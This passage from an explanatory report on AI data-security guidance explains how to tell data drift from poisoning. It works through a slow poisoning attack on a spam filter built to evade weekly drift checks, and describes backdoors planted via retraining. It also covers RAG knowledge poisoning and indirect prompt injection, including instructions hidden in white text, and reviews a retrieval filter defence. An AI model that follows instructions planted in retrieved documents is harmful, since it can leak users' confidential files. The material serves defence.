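The rule also ignores how rare attacks are. Suppose a system goes through 200 innocent changes for every attack, and that 10% of the innocent changes and all of the attacks are abrupt. There would then be 20 innocent abrupt changes for each attack, so an abrupt change would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being an attack. That is about ten times the 0.5% chance for any change, so abruptness is useful evidence. But the agencies' conclusion that an attack is "more likely" would still be wrong for about 95% of abrupt changes.

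A patient attacker can avoid abrupt changes. Suppose the spam filter's training data now includes 300 legitimate messages with an average of one link, and spam still averages 6 links, so the threshold is 3.5. To get spam with 5 links through, the attacker has to add 180 messages with 9 links each and the label "legitimate":

(300 × 1 + 180 × 9) / 480 = 4, so the threshold becomes (4 + 6) / 2 = 5

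Adding these messages all at once raises the threshold by 1.5 links. If the attacker adds ten a week for 18 weeks, the threshold never rises by more than 0.13 links in a week. An operator who compares each week with the one before would see what looks like ordinary drift. Comparing each week with the original data would reveal the whole change, but wouldn't by itself show whether customers had simply started to use more links.

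A backdoor can go undetected in both comparisons. If its trigger appears in 5 of 100,000 inputs and the model gets all five wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.005 percentage points. Drift alarms may miss cruder poisoning too. In *Online AutoML* (2026), researchers flipped labels to poison the training data of models that protect networks of connected devices. The drift alarms did not clearly overlap with the poisoned samples, and the researchers caution against treating drift as proof of poisoning.

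The rule is still useful for deciding what to look at first. A model that reads kilometres as miles is wrong about every distance, so a sudden change needs a quick response whatever its cause. Checking sudden changes first will also catch attackers who are in a hurry or have only one chance to alter the data. The rule becomes dangerous when it leads an operator to assume that gradual changes are harmless, because the operator may then retrain the model on an attacker's data.

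### Evidence that separates the causes

The speed of a change matters less than where it came from and what else changed with it:

| What to check | Suggests drift or a fault | Suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and supplier records | An update or new equipment on the same date | No recorded cause |
| Sources of the unusual data | Most sources changed | A few accounts or one supplier changed |
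| Approved data in storage | Hashes still match | Records have changed since approval |
| Errors on verified cases | Spread over many kinds of input | Concentrated where someone would benefit |

Each of these signs can be misleading. For example, a broken sensor also affects only one source, and matching hashes don't show whether the data was already poisoned when it arrived. A unit change is among the easiest causes to confirm because every value changes by the same factor.

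If the model has been retrained recently, the operator can also run the previous version on recent cases with verified answers. If the old version does worse, the world has probably changed and the retraining has helped. If it does better, something is probably wrong with the new training data. The operator then knows which data to examine and which version to use in the meantime, but not whether an attacker or a careless annotator caused the problem.

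The verified cases must come from somewhere an attacker can't reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in the March 2026 guidance that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is also poisoned. They accept that unexpected results can indicate either poisoning or drift, and don't repeat the earlier rule about speed.

### Retraining as a way in

The standard remedy for drift is to retrain the model, and NSA recommends regularly incorporating the latest data. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining after a drift alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. They report a gain in AUC of 0.44 over the unchanged model. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, at best slightly better than guessing. Such a low score is surprising, so the size of the gain is less certain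 than its direction.

Each round of retraining also gives an attacker a new opportunity. The 18-week attack on the spam filter shifts the threshold only because the team keeps adding new messages to the training data. NSA suggests comparing new data with the training data, but retraining can hide the attack from this check because each round adds the latest poisoned messages to the training data.

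Because malware changes quickly, some security systems select the files that differ most from earlier ones and add them to their training data. An attacker can exploit this by supplying such files on purpose. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested this in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, using correctly labelled harmless files that carried a hidden trigger. Retraining on these files could plant a backdoor that made the system later accept malware with the same trigger.

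Adding more poisoned data sometimes made the attack less successful, because some drift detectors learned to place files with the trigger further from harmless ones. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every newly added file came from the attacker, which is much more than a real attacker could expect. Their results therefore show that this kind of attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

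Attackers can also exploit the timing of retraining. An attacker who knows a fixed retraining schedule can add poisoned data just before each round, much like someone who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken. Retraining after an alarm is less predictable, but an attacker who can send unusual inputs may be able to trigger the alarm and so choose when retraining happens.

An organisation can keep retraining and still reduce these risks by holding new data for a few weeks before using it, limiting how much any one source contributes, and keeping the old model until the new one has passed a test on protected cases. Waiting often does little harm, because the correct answers arrive late anyway. Subasri and colleagues got their best results by retraining on the previous 60 days of data, a period they chose partly to allow for such delays. Limiting each source works against a single attacker.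 If no sender can supply more than 3 of the spam filter's legitimate messages, 3 messages with 9 links raise the threshold only from 3.5 to 3.54. The attacker would need 60 accounts to add all 180.

Retraining can also go wrong without an attacker. The risks Subasri and colleagues list include models forgetting what they learned earlier and feedback loops. For example, suppose a model correctly identifies patients in danger, doctors treat them, and most survive. A later version trained on those records may learn that such patients are safe.

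### User feedback as training data

Many systems also learn from their users. If the spam filter has a "not spam" button, each click can become a new training example labeled "legitimate". An attacker with accounts on the service can click the button too, and in the example above, ten clicks a week would be enough.

NSA and its partners hold feedback to the same standard as training data. They also want organisations to verify and validate a system each time new data or feedback enters the model. For the spam filter, the team would record which account clicked on which message, and when. It would check the clicks for unusual patterns before using them, then sign the approved batch and restrict who can edit it. As with other training data, the signature wouldn't show that the people who clicked were honest.

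Taken literally, this requirement rules out models that learn continuously from individual clicks, since the team can't run a full set of tests after each one. Weekly batches are more practical. They give the team time to notice, for example, that 40 new accounts have all approved messages from the same sender, and a clear earlier version to restore if a batch turns out to be bad. However, the filter takes up to a week longer to learn about a new kind of spam.

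The standard needs to apply only to feedback that can change the model or its tests. If a company only counts complaints for a monthly report, false complaints may mislead a manager but won't change the model's parameters.

### Documents a system looks up

The guidance's title refers to data used to operate AI systems as well as data used to train them, and some of the ten controls apply to both. The agencies want trusted data for operation, and encryption and access rules work as well for a document collection as for a training set. But most of what the agencies write about harmful content concerns training, and they don't discuss the documents that a system looks up while answering a question.

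Many organisations use language models this way, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the contractor connects its model to 5,000 maintenance documents. When a mechanic asks for a torque setting, software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the documents with the most similar numbers. It then gives the model those documents along with the question. The model's parameters don't change, so the contractor can add or correct a document without retraining.

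As with chatbots that search the web, an attacker can then influence answers without touching the training data. There are two main ways to do it:

| Attack | What the attacker puts in a document | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge poisoning | A false statement, such as a wrong torque setting | The model repeats it to the mechanic |
| Indirect prompt injection | An instruction addressed to the model | The model follows it, for instance by revealing other documents |

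Indirect prompt injection works because the model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text and can't reliably separate instructions from reference material. An attacker could hide an instruction in white text on a white page, where a reader wouldn't see it but the software would still pass it to the model. The risk grows when the system can also take actions, such as sending email.

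The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners name and briefly define this attack under data poisoning in the March 2026 guidance. They also mention "knowledge bases" among the data that AI systems use. But they give little advice on the attack. They suggest monitoring inputs and outputs for prompt injection, and refer readers to a separate list of risks for language models.

Researchers have made some progress against false statements. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that sits between the search software and the model. The first check groups the retrieved documents by meaning, using a different model from the one that found them, and keeps the largest group. The second discards documents that open by nearly repeating the question, a common way to push a poisoned document up the search results. If the two checks disagree, the filter uses a language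 model to check whether each document contradicts what that model learned in training.

For each of 100 questions from three standard collections, the researchers planted five false documents and retrieved 50 in total.

| Questions | Attacks that worked, no defence | With the filter | Accuracy lost compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 67% | 3% | 2 points |
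| HotpotQA (answers that combine several documents) | 87% | 14% | 16 points |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 64% | 4% | 6 points |

The filter was less effective against attackers who knew about it. When they reworded the question instead of repeating it, 32% of attacks on Natural Questions succeeded. Running the third check on every question cut that to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer. The main tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations old, so current models may give different results.

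The contractor would probably benefit less than these figures suggest. Its collection may hold only two or three documents about a particular truck, so there may be no large group of genuine documents to keep. The third check relies on what the model learned in training, so if the training data didn't include the correct torque setting, the filter keeps a document that gives a false one. The contractor would get more protection from controlling who can add documents and from showing the mechanic which manual an answer came from.

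Bin Munir and colleagues tested only false statements, and they describe prompt injection as a related but distinct problem. A hidden instruction needn't contradict any fact, so their third check might not detect it. Provenance helps when every document comes from the contractor's own staff, but it can't show whether a web page or a stranger's email is trustworthy. The contractor can limit the damage from those sources by restricting what the model can do. If a system that reads outside email can't open confidential files or send messages without a person's approval, a hidden instruction to leak those files is much less likely to succeed.
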